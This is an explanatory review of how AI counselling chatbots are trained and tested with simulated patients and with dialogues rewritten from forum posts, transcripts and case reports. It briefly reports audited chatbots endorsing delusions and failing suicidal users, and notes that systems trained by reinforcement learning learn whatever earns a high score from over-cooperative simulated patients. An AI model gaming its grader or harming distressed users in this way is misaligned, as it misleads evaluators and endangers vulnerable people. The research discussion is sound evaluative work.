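# Simulated patients and clinical realism in AI counselling systems

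## Why AI counselling systems use simulated patients

A counselling dialogue system is a chatbot that holds conversations meant to give psychological support. Some are built for this purpose, while others are general chatbots, such as ChatGPT, that people use for support whether or not the company intended it. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues, 2026) estimates that roughly 13 to 17 million adults and 5.4 million young people in the United States used them this way in 2025.

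Nearly all AI counselling systems now run on large language models, programs trained on a very large amount of text to produce plausible continuations of their input. Developers need example conversations to make a model behave like a counsellor, and more conversations to test whether it is safe. Recordings of therapy would be the natural source, but few developers can get them. Many instead use a simulated patient, a language model instructed or trained to play a person seeking psychological help. It works from a patient profile, a written description of the person's history, symptoms, beliefs and manner of speaking. Some papers call the simulated patient a client, a seeker or a user-agent.

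### How a general model becomes a counselling system

Prompting is the cheapest way to adapt a model for counselling. The developer writes instructions, such as to ask open questions and use techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT, which works on the links between thoughts, feelings and actions), and the software places them before every conversation without changing the model itself. However, Brown University's *New study* (2025) reported that chatbots still broke professional ethics standards when researchers prompted them to use evidence-based techniques.

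Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on chosen examples. For a counselling model, these can be counselling dialogues, from which it learns to imitate the counsellor's turns. *When Clients Stop Following* (Qin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to write 2,000 such dialogues, drawing on 80 cases of difficult patients from a CBT training manual, so the new model learned from therapy sessions written by another model.

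Preference training uses pairs of answers, one marked better than the other, to shift a model towards the better kind. Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025), in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, collected 26,483 statements by people seeking help and had four language models, drawn from a pool of twenty, answer each one. GPT-4o then acted as the judge model, scoring the answers against written criteria that specialists in social work and psychiatry had helped to write. The criteria included empathy, safety and whether a reply encourages clients to explore their own thoughts. Answers whose scores differed by at least one point on a five-point scale were paired, which produced about 36,000 pairs. The best model trained on them beat GPT-4o in 87% of comparisons. However, GPT-4o also judged those comparisons, and each one covered a single reply rather than a whole conversation.

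Reinforcement learning can train a system on whole conversations. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a psychiatrist's first interview with a new patient. A language model writes patient scenarios, and the system in training interviews a simulated patient who plays one of them. An automatic grader scores the transcript against a clinical checklist, and the training algorithm adjusts the system to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The cycle then repeats. Old transcripts, however many, could not replace the simulated patient, because the patient has to answer whatever the system says.

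### Why real sessions are scarce

Therapy is confidential, so client and therapist must both consent to recording before a session can become training data. Someone must also pay to transcribe the session and remove names, workplaces and other details that might identify the client. Qin and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both give privacy as the reason they lacked real conversations. Researchers who have such conversations tend not to release them. In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026) ran 101 interviews between volunteers and an AI interviewer and published their code, prompts and study data, but not the dialogues.

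The available transcripts often come from unusual sources. *Towards a Client-Centered Assessment of LLM Therapists by Client Simulation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) uses 300 counselling sessions that earlier researchers had transcribed from YouTube and Vimeo, so somebody had chosen to film and post each one. Real transcripts are also not always good examples to copy, since 87 of these 300 sessions are labelled as low-quality counselling in the source collections.

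Trying an untested system on people in distress would expose them to its mistakes. Schmidgall and colleagues asked 32 psychiatrists to play the patients "to avoid exposing real patients to an unvalidated system". Mohammadi and colleagues let volunteers talk to their interviewer, but if an urgent concern such as self-harm came up, the software stopped the interview, showed a fixed referral message and flagged the session for a human. The analysis excluded four interviews that ended this way. Stopping them was the right way to treat the volunteers, but it means careful human studies collect the least data on the conversations that matter most for safety.

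### From actors to language models

Medical educators faced the same difficulty long before chatbots. In 1963 the neurologist Howard Barrows, at the University of Southern California, coached a woman named Rose McWilliams to play "Patty Dugger", a patient with multiple sclerosis and paralysed legs. UMass Medical School's *Dr. Howard Barrows, MD Introduces World's 1st Standardized Patient* describes how Barrows based the role on a real patient, including that patient's anxiety, and drew up a checklist on which McWilliams recorded what each student did. The method was attractive because students could practise "without jeopardizing the health or welfare of real patients", according to the review *Standardized Patients in Medical Education*.

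The psychometrician Geoff Norman later coined the name "standardized patient", which stresses a different advantage, that every student meets the same problem. *The Evolution From Standardized to Virtual Patients in Medical Education* (Hamilton, Molzahn and McLemore, 2024) reports that all but eight of 195 American medical schools now advertise their use of such actors. It also notes that actors cost money, they tire, and their performances change over time. From the 1990s, medical schools also adopted virtual patients, computer programs that present a scripted case.

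Around 1971 the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and colleagues at Stanford wrote PARRY, an early simulated patient that imitated a man with paranoid delusions. *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients …* (Colby and Hilf, 1972) describes how it worked. The program classed each sentence the interviewer typed as malevolent, benevolent or neutral, and kept numerical levels of anger, fear and mistrust. Insults raised anger, threats raised fear, and mistrust rose with both. Friendly or neutral remarks lowered all three. The program then picked a ready-made reply from a list suited to the current levels, such as a hostile counter-attack when anger was high.

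Eight psychiatrists each interviewed a real patient and PARRY, a program that simulated a paranoid patient, by teletype. Colby and Hilf mailed the paired transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists and asked which was the machine. Of the 41 who answered, 21 were right, as were 32 of the 67 computer scientists who tried, both about what guessing would give. But the judges only read transcripts, and Colby and Hilf conceded that the program would fail if experts could question it themselves. The diagnosis probably helped too, since dodging questions is in character for a paranoid patient.

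*A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation* (Colby, Hilf and colleagues, 1971) reports that three clinicians who had talked to early versions of PARRY diagnosed brain damage. PARRY had misunderstood what they typed and wandered off the point, and they mistook this software fault for a symptom. The memo calls this kind of informal check, in which experts look at a model and say whether it seems right, too lenient to be conclusive.

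Engineers of spoken dialogue systems arrived at simulation separately, because of what Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues called a "classic chicken-and-egg problem" in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*. They needed conversations to train a system, but needed a working system to collect those conversations. Their simulated user, from 2007, followed a set of rules. It had a goal, such as finding a central bar that serves beer and getting its phone number, and a stack of things still to say. If the system offered a wine bar, the rules put a correction on top of the stack. After training on tens of thousands of simulated dialogues, the system was tested with 40 real people and found a correct venue in 145 of 160 conversations. The survey *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) still named the gap between simulated users and humans as the major limitation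 of the method. Counselling is a harder case than finding a bar, because it has no equally clear test of success.

Language models removed the need for scripts and rules, because a model given a profile can answer almost anything in fluent prose. Wang and colleagues explain why this appealed to people testing AI therapists. Actors are expensive, and playing a distressed person for long periods can itself be distressing. Actors would also be exposed to any harmful replies. And no human plays a part the same way twice, which makes it hard to compare chatbots.

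### Three uses, with different demands on realism

Developers use simulated patients to produce training dialogues, to test chatbots, and to give human counsellors practice. A simulated patient that is good enough for one of these purposes may be useless for another.

When simulated patients are used to generate dialogues for fine-tuning, the model learns from the counsellor's lines, so a slightly stilted patient may do little damage as long as it raises the problems real people raise. *PSI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for simulated patients with depression, notes that work of this kind gives less priority to the patient's design. The patient's realism matters more in reinforcement learning, because the system learns whatever earns a high score from that particular patient, even if the score depends on the patient's quirks. If the patient opens up, agrees and improves faster than real people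 do, the system will learn that a few warm sentences are enough.

A simulated patient used for testing must present problems the way real people do and react to a poor reply as a person would. In a safety audit, simulated patients talk with a chatbot, and a judge model or a clinician scores its replies for harm. Steenstra and colleagues audited six AI systems in 369 sessions, using 15 profiles of patients with alcohol problems, and found that some systems endorsed patients' delusions and failed to calm a suicidal crisis. Such failures are informative even if the simulated patient is somewhat unnatural, because the chatbot did produce the replies. An audit that finds no failures is much weaker evidence, since the patients may have been easy to counsel.

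Realistic behaviour is essential for teaching, as *PSI-Bench* also says, because trainees carry the habits they form in practice into the consulting room. In *Toward Accessible Psychotherapy Training Using AI-Driven Interactive Patient Avatars*, Riachi, Kamber and colleagues (2026) built a spoken virtual patient from profiles of real therapy sessions, with automatic feedback each time the trainee speaks. The patient's manner also matters. Hamilton and colleagues cite research in which medical students diagnosed less accurately when the virtual patient seemed less friendly.

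### What clinical realism means

Clinical realism is how closely a dialogue resembles one with a real help-seeker. It has four parts, and a simulated patient can do well on one and badly on another. To measure clinical realism, researchers usually need reference dialogues, which are human conversations they compare with the simulated ones.

Wording covers vocabulary, length, hesitation and slips. When Mohammadi and colleagues gave a model only a clinical case and an instruction to play the patient, psychology experts flagged artificial expression in 12 of 30 interviews.

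**Behaviour** is what the patient does in the conversation. Its two most important parts are disclosure and resistance. Disclosure is how much a patient reveals, how directly and how soon. Resistance is doubt, deflection, refusal or ambivalence towards the counsellor's suggestions. The same experts flagged excessive disclosure in 11 of the 30 plain role-plays. Detailed profiles marked each fact as one to volunteer, to mention when relevant, to give only on a direct question or to hold back at first. With these profiles, the count fell to 3 of 30.

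**Change over time** is the pace at which mood, trust and symptoms shift within and between sessions. Qin and colleagues observed that simulated patients often went from resisting to complying within a few turns, which looks like therapeutic progress and inflates the counsellor's score. PARRY had a cruder version of this problem because it began every interview in the same state.

The **range of people** that simulated patients represent can be judged only across the whole set of patients. Two people with the same total on a depression questionnaire may have quite different symptoms, one sleepless and agitated, the other slow and numb. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared 17 models with real respondents who had the same totals and found 1.5 to 11 times less variation among the simulated patients. On most questionnaires, the simulated patients reported nearly every symptom at a middling level.

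A simulated patient who sounds real but hides nothing cannot show whether a chatbot would uncover a hidden crisis. For example, a simulated nurse might have a profile that says she drinks heavily, has thoughts of suicide and has told nobody. Her messages are short and tired, with the odd typing error, and a clinician would find them believable. But she mentions the drinking and the suicidal thoughts in her second message, so the chatbot responds with concern and a crisis line, and passes the test. A real nurse with the same history might say only that she isn't sleeping and ask for tips. If the chatbot gives her tips, nothing in the transcript looks harmful, but the chatbot has missed the drinking and the suicidal thoughts. Schmidgall and colleagues found that their own system had this fault and sometimes omitted the questions that would have uncovered a hidden crisis.

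Predictive validity is how well results obtained with simulated patients forecast results with real users. Realism should improve it, but does not guarantee it and is not always necessary. Schatzmann's simulated user was only a list of pending requests, but a system trained on it worked for real callers. Actors are the most lifelike simulated patients, yet Steenstra and colleagues report that no study has shown that assessments with them can predict harm to real clients.

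### Reading the agreement figures

Much of the evidence on realism consists of ratings by people or judge models, so it matters whether the raters agree. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases in which raters give the same answer. Zhang and colleagues had two therapists choose the better answer in each of 200 pairs, and the therapists made the same choice in 174 of them (87%).

Some of that agreement is due to chance, since two people choosing at random between two answers would match half the time. Kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible above chance. If chance agreement is 50%, the therapists' kappa is (0.87 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.74. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. By a common convention, values above about 0.6 count as substantial agreement.

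Correcting for chance agreement matters most when the thing being rated is rare, as dangerous replies usually are. Suppose two clinicians read 100 dialogues and each flags five as dangerous, but only one dialogue is on both lists. They agree on 92 of the 100, but they would agree on about 90 if each flagged five at random, so kappa is only 0.16.

Krippendorff's alpha, or alpha for short, has the same end points and serves a similar purpose for any number of raters, even when some have skipped items. On a five-point scale, it can also treat 1 versus 5 as a worse disagreement than 4 versus 5. Cronbach's alpha, which appears in many of the same papers, instead measures whether scores on the questions within one questionnaire rise and fall together.

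Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores move together. It ranges from 1 (they rise together) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (one rises as the other falls). It does not show that the scores are the same. If a judge model gives every dialogue one point more than a clinician does, the correlation is a perfect 1, but the judge model will still pass chatbots that the clinician would fail.

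## Dialogues made from social-media posts and advice forums

People who cannot or will not see a therapist often describe their problems online, on Reddit, a site made up of topic forums called subreddits, or on advice sites where counsellors or volunteers answer. These posts are public, plentiful and free, which makes them the easiest substitute for the therapy recordings that developers cannot get. Each exchange consists of one long post and one long reply, so developers have a language model rewrite it as a dialogue to train chatbots that talk in turns.

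### From post to dialogue

*PsyQA* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2021) collected 22,346 questions and 56,063 answers from the advice column of Yixinli, a Chinese mental health platform with about 22 million users. *SMILE* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2023) then used ChatGPT to turn this collection into conversations.

Sun and colleagues dropped questions whose keywords showed that the poster was not seeking help, such as "popular science" and "hot news", and kept only answers of more than 100 words. Their software deleted nicknames, phone numbers and links, and Yixinli's staff had already checked the posts by hand for personal details. Qiu and colleagues then removed traces of the forum. They replaced "thread starter", the usual way to address a poster, with "you", and deleted the virtual hugs that Yixinli's volunteers like to send, so that the chatbot would not act too much like a person. They also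 cut off any question-and-answer pair at 1,800 characters to fit the model's limits, so ChatGPT did not receive the ends of the 757 longest.

A short prompt instructed ChatGPT to act as a psychologist and dialogue rewriter, and to turn the pair into at least ten exchanges between a help-seeker and a supporter, with messages of a length that suits counselling. Software then removed dialogues that lacked speaker labels, ended in English or had fewer than five turns (a turn is one message from each side). The remaining 55,165 dialogues, called SMILECHAT, average 5.7 turns, little more than half the minimum in the prompt.

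The rewriting model has to supply a lot, as this invented example shows. A woman posts: "I moved to nights in March and I can't sleep. I keep snapping at my kids and I feel like a terrible mother. My husband says I should just quit." A volunteer answers: "You're not a terrible mother, you're exhausted. Keep the bedroom dark and go to bed at the same time every day. Ask your manager whether you can go back to days."

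A six-message dialogue made from a post and its reply might read as follows, with italics marking sentences found in neither text. The client writes, "I moved to nights in March and I can't sleep." The counsellor answers, "*Thank you for telling me. How are things at home?*" She writes back, "I keep snapping at my kids and I feel like a terrible mother. *I hate myself for it afterwards.*" The counsellor says, "You're not a terrible mother, you're exhausted. Keep the bedroom dark and go to bed at the same time every day." She replies, "*That makes sense. I'll try it tonight.* My husband says I should just quit." The counsellor ends with "Ask your manager whether you can go back to days. *I'm sure things will get better.*"

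Six of the twelve sentences are invented, and they include nearly everything that makes the text a conversation. The counsellor finds the problem with a single question because the model wrote that question from a post that already contained the answer. The woman accepts the sleep advice because nothing in the post shows how she would have responded. A real night worker with children at home might have said that she can't keep regular hours. A careful counsellor would also ask whether she ever thinks of harming herself. The post doesn't mention this, so the model must either leave the question out or make up her reply.

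### The corpora of 2021 to 2023

Certified counsellors wrote 8% of PsyQA's answers, volunteers hired by the platform wrote 35%, and other users wrote the rest. Many of these users were experienced, since the people answering had replied to more than 250 questions each on average.

The largest collection is also Chinese. *SoulChat* (Chen, Xing and colleagues, 2023) uses 215,813 questions and 619,725 answers from a data outsourcing service, so it is unclear how many of the questions came from people describing their own troubles. ChatGPT rewrote them as dialogues and was instructed to make the counsellor show empathy through listening, comfort, trust and recognition, so the warmth of the dialogues is weak evidence of how warm the original answers were. The collection has 2,300,248 training samples, each made up of a counsellor's reply and the conversation before it, so one dialogue can yield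 several samples.

For English dialogues, developers have mainly used Counsel Chat and Reddit. Counsel Chat is a public website where professional counsellors answer strangers' questions, partly to meet potential clients. In *Curating a Large-Scale Motivational Interviewing Dataset using Peer Support Forums*, Welivita and Pu (2022) compared Counsel Chat with RED, a set of about 1.2 million exchanges they had gathered from eight subreddits.

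| Corpus | Language | Raw material | Size | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsyQA | Chinese | Yixinli advice column | 22,346 questions, 56,063 answers | Platform moderators, then software filters |
| SMILECHAT | Chinese | PsyQA | 55,165 dialogues | Software, for format and length |
| SoulChat's corpus | Chinese | Outsourced questions and answers | 2,300,248 samples | Word filters and manual proofreading |
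| Counsel Chat | English | Counsellors' answers on a public site | 2,129 pairs | Trained counsellors labelled 1,000 pairs |
| RED | English | Eight subreddits | About 1.2 million exchanges | Software cleaning; trained counsellors labelled 1,000 exchanges |

Counsel Chat is small by today's standards, but researchers still use its questions to test models. *CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) is one such test, built with 100 mental health professionals who made 2,000 evaluations of single answers.

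### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Some newer corpora use the same method as earlier ones with more recent material. *Empathy-R1* (2025) introduces a set of 40,959 questions and 168,470 answers from Chinese counselling platforms and forums, on the ground that PsyQA no longer reflects how people in China describe distress. One newer worry among people who post is that their skills will become obsolete and that somebody or something will replace them. Zhang's *AuraDial* contains more than 300,000 single exchanges and 90,000 longer dialogues, most of which start from real users' queries, and adds a rephrasing step to make the replies sound more human.

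Hu, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Empathy*, departed from the usual method by discarding the forum's replies. They took 8,752 distinct Reddit posts and had a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek judge each writer's emotions, decide whether the conversation should have one, two or three rounds, and give each round a theme. The model then made up a counsellor's response to the post and a plausible next message from the patient. A DeepSeek reasoning model wrote the final version of the counsellor's reply to each patient message, along with a long chain of reasoning based on the standard diagnostic manuals and several schools of therapy. The corpus also uses patient messages from two existing counselling datasets, and has 19,302 dialogues in total.

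This removes the amateur advice but also the human helper. After the original post, even the patient's turns are replies to an invented counsellor. The quality checks were also automatic. They assessed whether the reasoning was complete, fitted the conversation, matched the reply and followed the clinical frameworks. The same model built the dialogues and ran the checks, so it could easily have missed flaws it had introduced.

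*Aligning with Lived Experience* (2026) tries to stop the model from inventing anything. Its prompt has a model merge the comments under a Reddit post into one reply, and every suggestion must be traceable to a comment. However, the prompt also forbids any hint that the reply summarises a thread and allows phrases such as "I've found that...", so the reply can present several people's experiences as one person's. *LLUMI* (2026) trains a model to help people write supportive Reddit comments, not to counsel them, and uses the community's feedback as a guide to which comments are good. This is a more modest use of forum data and a better match for what the data contains.

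Qiu and Lan, who were both members of the SMILE team, now argue in *PsyDial* (2025) that counselling systems need real conversations with the same client over a long period. Developers have built a different, smaller group of corpora from transcripts of such conversations.

### Who posts, and which posts survive

Everyone in these corpora chose to describe a problem in writing, in public, and in enough detail for a stranger to respond. Hu and colleagues deliberately used long posts with plenty of background. Such posts favour people who already know what is wrong and can explain it. Someone who would tell a counsellor only that they are tired, and say more only after several questions, is unlikely to write one. Because the posters are anonymous, researchers cannot compare their ages or illnesses with those of people in treatment. Chen and colleagues list this missing information as a limitation,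 because adults and adolescents expect different solutions.

The posts that matter most for safety are also the most likely to be removed. Yixinli's moderators block unsafe content before researchers can collect it. Chen and colleagues filtered samples that contained words for suicide and removed any conversation they thought could harm the user or others. This is reasonable, since training on a careless model-written reply to a suicidal person is dangerous, but it also makes the safety results hard to interpret. Three psychology experts rated replies from four models, including one with no counselling training, on dialogues from the SoulChat corpus and SMILECHAT. All four models got a perfect safety score, but the test cannot show which of them handle dangerous conversations badly because those conversations had been removed.

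The filtering is incomplete, and not every corpus is filtered. RED includes posts from a subreddit called suicidewatch. In PsyQA, the moderators seem to have missed some signs of crisis. Three raters with psychology training examined 100 of its human answers for ethical risk, and four answers were marked as overlooking a possible crisis in the question, each by only one rater. Hu and colleagues class 1% of their dialogues as critical, and concede that their evaluation did not directly assess whether the trained model recognises a crisis or refers people to professional care.

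Psychosis can be missing from a corpus even when nobody filters it out. Posters on Yixinli choose from nine topics, including marriage, career and emotion, but not psychosis. A man who is sure that his neighbours are spying on him would probably ask for advice about neighbours. Volunteers who took the question at face value would give him practical tips, and the corpus would record the exchange as a dispute between neighbours. This matters for the replies because, as Welivita and Pu point out, "You're not alone" may comfort a person with depression but could harm a person with paranoia.

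Most diagnoses in forum data come from the writers themselves. Someone who posts in a depression subreddit may have a diagnosis, may suspect they have depression, or may be calling a bad month depression. Clinicians can ask about duration, drugs and physical illness before making a diagnosis, but a model that rewrites posts as dialogues has only the post. In Hu and colleagues' corpus, 41% of the dialogues are nevertheless labelled severe and 48% moderate, and the counsellor's part includes pages of diagnostic reasoning. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this reasoning follows clinical patterns but is not verified clinical decision-making. A model trained on it could learn to sound confident about diagnoses that no clinician has made.

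Forum data also shows almost nothing of how people change over time. The exchanges in RED average 2.66 turns, and nobody in them comes back a month later to say whether the advice worked. Dialogues rewritten from forum posts are short too. SMILECHAT's average 5.7 turns, while the 50 real text-based counselling sessions that Qiu and colleagues collected, each about 50 minutes long, averaged 31. A model that compresses a session this much has to bring the client from complaint to relief in a few messages, which is one way a corpus ends up with many over-cooperative patients.

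*MindTailor* (2026) tries to recover some of the missing history by using a person's earlier posts to draw up a case formulation, a clinician's working account of what causes and maintains a problem. Several simulated counsellors from different schools of therapy then criticise a draft reply. The earlier posts give the system more information, but only about people who post repeatedly, and they do not show how a person responds to a counsellor.

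### Advice written as counselling

Welivita and Pu measured how forum replies differ from counselling practice. They hired 12 trained counsellors to label about 17,000 sentences from Counsel Chat and RED, a dataset of Reddit dialogues. The labels came from a coding system for motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that draws out the client's own reasons for change. The system treats advice without permission as a fault because it tends to make people defensive. On Reddit, 93% of the advice came without permission, compared with 77% among the professionals on Counsel Chat.

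The labels are not very reliable. Agreement between the first two annotators was only fair (a kappa of 0.34) and rose to 0.55 after other counsellors settled the disputes. On Counsel Chat, one of the distinctions they confused most often was whether advice was given with permission. Regardless of that distinction, information, advice and orders together make up 62% of the counsellors' sentences, and open questions less than 3%. Peers gave more sympathy and talked far more about themselves than the counsellors did.

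These professionals presumably ask more questions in their own consulting rooms. On a website they get one answer and can't ask permission or wait for a reply, so they explain and advise. The answers in PsyQA are similar. In the 4,012 that Sun and colleagues' annotators labelled, interpretation and direct guidance make up about 80% of the text. Interpretation means telling people something about themselves that they have not said, such as "I think you love your mom very much." Qiu and colleagues say that counsellors generally should not challenge a client at the start of a conversation, yet ChatGPT has to build the supporter's side from an answer that is half interpretation. Rewriting splits the answer into shorter messages with questions between them, but the conclusions about the client were written before any question was asked.

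Comparisons of single answers can hide this problem. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) compared therapists' and language models' written answers to real questions. Both users and therapists rated the models' answers higher for clarity, respect and supportiveness, but still preferred human therapists. A written answer can be clear and kind without its writer having to learn more about the person, which is much of a counsellor's work.

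### The rewriting model's own voice

The best argument for starting from real posts is that a language model's dialogues are repetitive without them. Qiu and colleagues had ChatGPT write 500 dialogues with no source text, 500 from a topic alone and 500 from real question-and-answer pairs. The first set contained 4,174 different tokens (words or pieces of words), the second 6,032 and the third 10,447, compared with 11,785 in the original pairs. The dialogues based on real pairs kept most of the originals' variety but still resembled one another more than the originals did. Qiu and colleagues suspect this is because of ChatGPT's habitual word choices.

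They also call the dialogues lifelike, but the evidence for this is weaker. They compared numerical representations of each text's meaning and found that a rewritten dialogue stayed close to its source. This shows that rewriting preserved the content, but not that the result resembles a counselling session, because the source was not one.

Message lengths suggest that clients do less of the talking in these dialogues than in real counselling sessions. In the 50 real sessions, clients' messages averaged 40 characters and counsellors' 24. In SMILECHAT, help-seekers' messages average 26 characters and supporters' 29. The imbalance is larger in Hu and colleagues' corpus, where the counsellor's messages average 519 tokens and the patient's 222.

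*CounselTraj* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a model to rewrite Japanese counselling dialogues in the style language models use for clients, and the prompt in effect defines that style. Every client message should be complete, organised and rich in information, with reasons and summaries where possible. Short answers such as "um" or "yes" must become full sentences. Real counsellors often notice reluctance in those short answers. A chatbot trained on clients who always explain themselves has no examples of how to respond to one who doesn't.

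### Consent and re-identification

Researchers who use posts usually argue that the data is already open. Welivita and Pu call analysing Reddit "fair play", since users are anonymous and know that their words stay on the site unless they delete them. Reddit's privacy policy also allows outsiders to collect public posts. Sun and colleagues signed an agreement with Yixinli and note that its posters knew their questions would be public. The scientific argument for using posts is that they show problems in people's own words, without the influence of a researcher's questions or a model's imitation of depressed speech. The vocabulary counts from SMILE give this argument some support.

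People may know that strangers can read their posts without agreeing that a company may use them to build a counsellor. Welivita and Pu cite earlier research that users rarely read or fully understand a website's terms. The platform gave permission for PsyQA, and the posters had no separate say. Hu and colleagues reused posts from three existing Reddit corpora, one of them made to identify depression, so some posts served first as examples for a detector and then as the basis for clients in a training set. Deleting the original post would not remove it from any of these copies.

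Removing usernames does not make a post anonymous. Anyone who pastes an unusual sentence into a search engine may find the original post, the account and its other posts. For this reason, Welivita and Pu share only paraphrased excerpts. Sun and colleagues release PsyQA only to researchers who promise not to contact or identify anyone. Rewriting posts with a language model offers some protection because the new sentences no longer match the old ones, but the facts remain. A relative may still recognise the writer from the combination of a rare illness, an occupation and a family event.

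Chen and colleagues went further and filtered samples containing the Chinese words for "I am", which usually come before a job, a name or a role. This protects the people who wrote the posts but also removes much of the information about who they are. Privacy and realism conflict here because the exact wording that makes a post valuable as evidence of how people talk about distress also makes its writer easy to find.

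## Dialogues made from counselling transcripts, case notes and role-play

Forum posts contain little of counselling's back-and-forth, so some developers start from material that counsellors produce: recordings of sessions, written case reports, teaching videos and role-plays. Papers often call the resulting dialogues real, whatever their source. In a recorded dialogue, a person seeking help talked to a counsellor about their own life. In an acted dialogue, people produced every line, but at least one of them was playing a part. In a reconstructed dialogue, a language model wrote some or all of the lines from a record of counselling. Researchers use all three types as reference dialogues, so a simulated patient that matches "human" conversation may only match an actor's performance.

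### Recordings cut into question-and-answer pairs

For *ChatCounselor*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built a training set, Psych8k, from 260 English-language counselling recordings, each about an hour long, supplied by accredited counsellors. They wanted to avoid forum answers, which they thought gave advice too quickly. Raw transcripts were also hard to use because many exchanges contained too little information for a model to learn from.

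GPT-4 edited the transcripts in two steps. It first removed names and split each transcript into stretches of ten rounds. It then condensed each stretch into one message from the patient and one reply from the counsellor, each more than 50 words long. The reply could include one question if the patient was worried, and none if the patient was feeling better. This produced 8,187 pairs, about 31 per recording.

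In the first prompt, Liu and colleagues also told GPT-4 to skip any words that would trigger OpenAI's content policy. Talk of suicide or abuse may well trigger it, in which case this step removed sentences that are very important for safety. They do not report how much text was cut.

Their example shows how condensing changes a conversation. Sara has lost a baby, and her therapist asks in turn about her marriage, her past depression and depression in her family. The therapist then asks whether she is open to CBT or medication. Sara answers that she doesn't want written homework, and doesn't want medication because she hopes to conceive again. In the condensed pair, Sara refuses medication before the counsellor asks about treatment, and her refusal of homework is missing. The counsellor still asks whether she would consider CBT, which usually involves written homework, or a combination of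 therapy and medication. The pair therefore trains a model on a counsellor suggesting medication that the patient has just refused.

Cutting a transcript into stretches loses more when a reply depends on a remark in a different stretch, as in this invented example. Five minutes into a session, a client mentions that his brother died on the ring road in March. Half an hour later the counsellor asks, "How was the drive here?" The client is silent for ten seconds, gives a short laugh and says, "Fine. I go through town now. It takes forever." The counsellor answers, "You don't have to use that road until you're ready."

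A pair made from the last two remarks contains a man's complaint about a slow drive and a counsellor's baffling reply. A model told to produce a sensible pair would probably replace the reply, perhaps with "Long journeys can be tiring. Could you set off a little earlier?" The death is mentioned in an earlier pair, if that pair was kept. The transcript may not have recorded the silence or the laugh, which were the signs that "fine" was untrue. Nothing in the pair explains why the counsellor asked about the drive, so a model trained on it could learn to ask about travel as small talk.

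Cleaning removes some of these signs before anyone cuts the transcript. For *Scaling Therapy Supervision* (2026), researchers transcribed 420 real therapy sessions, then deleted fillers such as "um", short therapist responses such as "Yeah", and bracketed notes such as stage directions. This suited their purpose of having a language model assess therapists' technique. For *VERVE* (2023), a system that rewrites counsellors' replies, researchers took single exchanges from transcripts and dropped every client message shorter than 16 words, which would exclude a reluctant client's "I suppose so".

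Liu and colleagues do not explain how the counsellors got the recordings or what the clients had agreed to. The review *Large Language Models in Mental Health Care* (2024) lists Psych8k as real-life counselling, while Qiu and Lan label it synthetic. "Synthetic" fits the text better, since GPT-4 wrote the training sentences.

New counselling sessions are expensive to collect. *PsyDT* (2024) recruited volunteers to talk to a counsellor, who then corrected the records and blacked out sensitive details. The twelve cases cost $2,000. A model then used them as examples of the counsellor's style while rewriting 5,000 forum exchanges as dialogues.

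### Case reports expanded into dialogues

Counsellors also write up cases, and some Chinese platforms publish the reports. In *CPsyCoun*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 4,700 reports from two of these platforms, Yidianling and Psy525, and kept the 3,134 that were complete and covered a single case. The platforms had already anonymised the reports, but the researchers also removed private information with software rules, rewriting by hand and proofreading.

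A report gives the type of problem, the counselling method, a short description of the client, an account of the consultation and the counsellor's reflections. The counsellor writes the account in the third person and includes no dialogue, so a language model has to invent what the client and counsellor said. In one example, the client is a 24-year-old woman with social phobia, and the counsellor recalls using hypnotherapy and "systematic analysis" to help her find the root of the problem.

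The Chinese model GLM-4 did this in two steps. It first played a supervisor, who turned the report into a counselling note with a plan for the conversation. It then played the counsellor and wrote both sides of the dialogue from the report and the note. The dialogues average 8.7 turns. On 140 cases, GPT-4 scored them above dialogues from a simpler prompt, with 3.44 against 2.25 for professionalism and 2.64 against 2.04 for authenticity. GPT-4 had no real session to compare them with, so the authenticity score reflects the model's own standard for counselling. Both methods got the same safety score in every case.

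Case reports have a clear advantage over forum posts because a professional has seen the client and chosen a method. But they contain only what the counsellor noticed, remembered and wanted to publish. Counsellors probably prefer to write up cases that went well, and a client who left after one session gives them little to report.

Case reports can also cover a whole course of treatment, which forum posts rarely do. The dialogues in *Psychological Counseling Cannot Be Achieved Overnight* (2025) start from published reports that record the client's state and the goals reached in each session. A newer Chinese corpus, PsychEval, uses GPT-5 and 369 case reports from psychology journals. Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* that the PsychEval prompt requires the client to show at least one form of mild resistance and to drift off the subject once or twice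 in every session. The resistance in these dialogues therefore comes from the prompt, and the client in the original report may not have resisted at all.

Qiu and Lan kept more of the original conversation. They built their PsyDial corpus from 2,382 real sessions on Xinling, a Chinese platform where professional counsellors held free text sessions of about 50 minutes. They deleted every client message and had GPT-4o write replacements, guided by a similar question from the PsyQA advice column. A model then reworded the counsellor's messages to fit, which lengthened them from 24 to 31 characters on average.

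PsyDial keeps much of what real counsellors did and when they did it, but its clients are fictitious. Gong and colleagues point out that GPT-4o had access to the counsellor's later messages while it wrote the client's earlier ones. A client written this way will seem to respond well to the counsellor, so the corpus is poor evidence of how people react to counselling.

### Teaching videos and role-play

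Role-play avoids invented text because people speak or type every line. The AnnoMI corpus contains 133 English transcripts of videos that demonstrate motivational interviewing. According to *PhilHumans* (2024), its makers got the video owners' explicit consent and paid for professional transcription. Therapists then labelled what the counsellor was doing in each utterance and whether the client was leaning towards or against change.

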